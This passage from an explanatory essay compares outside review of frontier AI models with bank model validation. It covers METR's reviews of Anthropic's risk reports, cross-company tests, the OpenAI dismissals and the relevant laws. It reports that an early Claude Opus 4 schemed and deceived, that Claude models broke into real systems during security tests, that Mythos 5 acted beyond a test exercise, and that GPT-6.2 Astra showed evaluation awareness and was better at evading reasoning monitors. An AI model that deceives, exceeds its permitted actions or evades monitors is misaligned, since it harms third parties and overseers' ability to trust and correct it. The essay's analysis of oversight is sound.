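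A much deeper review ran from August 12 to October 29. METR committed the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In total, the review took roughly half a year of one person's work. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

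Some reviews also cover models that developers use only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A bank can usually keep an unvalidated credit model away from borrowers, but an AI agent that writes a developer's code could do damage before any customer uses it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

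In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. This was a form of benchmarking, though the companies compared how models behave, whereas a bank compares numerical estimates.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall in its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. In its companion report, OpenAI wrote that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make false statements. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

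That last comparison shows why a gap between two models needs interpretation. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 25 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 60 right. The second gives 35 more right answers than the first, but also 35 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

The companies had already run many of these tests on their own models, so they may have fixed the faults the tests were best at finding. A rival's tests are valuable because they are designed to find different faults. But the companies train their models in similar ways and may share blind spots, and a competitor has its own commercial interests. The exercise covered models already on the market, so it could not affect their initial release.

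### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages, including a section on *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

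Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. It argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways it doesn't know about, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. It gives four reasons for the claim about unknown misalignment, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones.

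A reviewer has to ask how likely such lines of support are to fail together. If a badly misaligned model had a 30% chance of passing each of four independent checks, it would pass all four less than 1% of the time. If a single weakness undermines every check, such as the model's ability to recognize a test, the chance could be close to 30%. Correlated defaults in a loan portfolio pose the same problem, but nobody has the data to estimate the correlation between failures of these checks.

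*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, is the newest outside review in this section. The three METR reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's methodology but agreed that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. Its comments led to small clarifications and a change to METR's methodology, but did not change the conclusions.

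A validator who reads only the developer's document can spot gaps in the reasoning but can't find evidence that the developer left out. METR's reviews of another section, on whether AI could dangerously speed up research, show what reviewers gain from more access.

Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, and METR objected that the sample was small. With 15 respondents, for example, even a unanimous "no" would be compatible with up to 18% of all users disagreeing. METR's other objections were that the answer options were coarse, the wording was poor, and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response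 as a "no".

METR also pointed out that the argument didn't cover the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the public report did not adequately support its conclusion, even with the revisions METR expected Anthropic to make. The review also came late, since by May Anthropic had introduced the more capable Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

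The main question in the August report was whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, the point at which the company thinks self-improving AI may start to become a concern. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. The company's central estimate there was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

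In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold. Whether they had is hard to settle. METR separately estimated that Anthropic's benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

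When an estimate is this close to a limit, small choices determine which side it falls on, and the company made most of those choices. The August report also introduced an updated threshold for automated research. The update may be well justified, but a bank validator would want to see the new figures compared with the old threshold too, because JPMorgan's traders escaped a limit when the bank changed the measurement it applied to.

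### Skill, independence and influence

METR has the skill to challenge a developer. It caught a miscounted survey answer and recognized that 1.97 should not be described as "not yet 2". Its main technical limitation is a shortage of time, information and sufficiently hard tests.

METR's independence is harder to judge. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, but the company lets METR use its models for free and decides how much METR can see. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and personal ties that would disqualify an accountant from auditing the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have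 strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them.

Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's risk analysis after Gyges wrote, and METR has published conclusions unwelcome to the company. But the objection about authority still holds, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

Confidentiality also limits outside review. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which may well be true, and it let METR disclose that the redactions existed and mattered. Readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. Banks also keep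 their validation reports confidential, but a bank supervisor can demand to read them.

Outside reviewers have influenced developers in several cases. The clearest case before a release was Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Apollo Research tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it inside or outside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's *system card*, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model. It released a later version instead, after further training, and concluded from its own tests that the problem was largely gone. Since Anthropic was still training the model anyway, the case doesn't show that Apollo delayed the release or that the company would have accepted the same advice about a finished product.

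CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed them within one business day. Developers have good reason to act on findings like these, since the flaws are easy to demonstrate and fix.

A reviewer's request for records can also lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company describes this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

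None of these cases shows an outside reviewer delaying a release that a developer was determined to make. Amodei lists a delay to Mythos among the costly steps Anthropic took for safety, but presents it as the company's own decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the risk report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August edition.

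### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR took place, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's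 messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company can have a legitimate confidentiality rule and still enforce it in a way that makes staff afraid to help a reviewer. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorized them to share.

A developer can reduce this danger by telling employees in writing what they may share with an evaluator and who decides unclear cases. Bank supervisors depend less on such arrangements because the law lets them examine a bank's records and question its staff.

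### Rare harms, outgrown tests and models that recognize a test

Even a reviewer with full access has few outcomes to check predictions against, because the harms that matter most have rarely or never happened. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that exercise was probably between 11% and 35%. The institute published an account of the incident in August and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

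A behavior that common is easy to detect. But suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks. A reviewer who runs 1,000 tests has a 99% chance of never seeing it. As with a loan portfolio without defaults, a clean record would rule out only rates above about 0.3%. At a rate of one in 100,000, a company that runs ten million tasks a year should expect about 100 such events.

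A developer's own logs contain far more cases than an outside reviewer could generate. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then examined the 9.2 million that this scan flagged and found no other case as serious. But these transcripts came largely from tests and training, so they are weaker evidence of how the models behave for customers. The search also depended on an AI reviewer that may share the blind spots of the models it checks.

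Models can also become too capable for existing tests to measure. METR could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities with its 38 tasks, and a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR estimated that the length of software tasks models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours.

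At that pace, a model would be able to complete tasks four times as long, which would take a person about 108 hours each, within about seven months. To time three people on each of 50 such tasks, METR would have to pay for about 16,000 hours of skilled work, or about a year's work for eight people. By the time they finished, these tasks might also be too easy for the newest models.

Tests work best when the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, which it may not do if it can tell that someone is testing it. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), records more signs of it than in the previous model. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of its August report.

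These signs make a good test result less informative, though they don't prove that a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching. Secret tests, like a regulator's private stress-test model, keep developers from training for the questions, but a model may still recognize an unfamiliar test from its artificial setting. Reviewers therefore have good reason to study records of the model's real work as well.

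### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show compliance. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own tests. They don't have to use outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if they search for a suitable evaluator but can't find one. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organizations can do such evaluations.

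California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside evaluators, and to state in their release documents how far they involved them. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require any outside testing. It protects employees who report certain dangers to public authorities or to responsible people within the company, but it's not clear that this covers employees who talk to a private evaluator such as METR. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law.

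Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

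Under all three, the developer usually still chooses the evaluator and negotiates the evaluator's access. The EU's code comes closest to requiring independent validation, but it gives the evaluator no power to approve or reject a model.

### Proposals to borrow from financial risk management

Some researchers want AI developers to use the methods of bank risk management and to be supervised as banks are. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a developer set out the steps by which its model could cause harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. Independent experts would audit the estimates, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit set in advance.

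Touzet and colleagues argue that current tests stop too early in this chain. A model's score on a hacking benchmark is only one input to an estimate of the harm it could cause. If a model solves 80% of the problems, nobody yet knows how many attacks it would make possible or how much damage they would do.

One objection is that the other inputs may be guesses. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that data are scarce, that developers cannot fully explain their models, and that laboratory behavior may not carry over to other settings. They propose using structured expert judgment and stating the uncertainty openly. But developers would also have a reason to favor low estimates, as the German banks did once their default estimates affected their capital. A regulator would have even less data to catch them with.

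*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, adapts the banks' formula for expected loss to AI agents. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can affect. Suppose a payment agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending a payment wrongly, each payment puts $50,000 at risk, and the company typically fails to recover 40% of that amount. The expected loss is 0.0001 × $50,000 × 0.4 = $2 per payment, or $200,000 over 100,000 payments.

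A company can budget for a loss like that, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that budgeting stops working when many agents share one underlying model. If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, an average of one will fail per year, whether or not their failures are independent. All 100 failing in the same year is practically impossible if the agents are independent, but it could happen once in a century if they share a flaw. Adding more agents of the same kind would then make the disaster larger.

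They also find that irreversible harms, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, have no equivalent of the capital that lets a bank absorb bad loans. They prove that monitoring cannot replace prevention in such cases, but the proof assumes that no reviewer can intercept the action in time. That assumption fails where a developer can make an agent wait for approval, so the practical question is which actions the developer can hold for approval.

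A broader objection is that frontier models, like the AI assistants that banks use, have no single purpose to review. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most AI standards were written for systems with narrow uses. A frontier model's abilities depend on its instructions, the tools it can reach and the other software around it, so a review of the model alone may miss a danger that appears only when a customer connects the model to something else.
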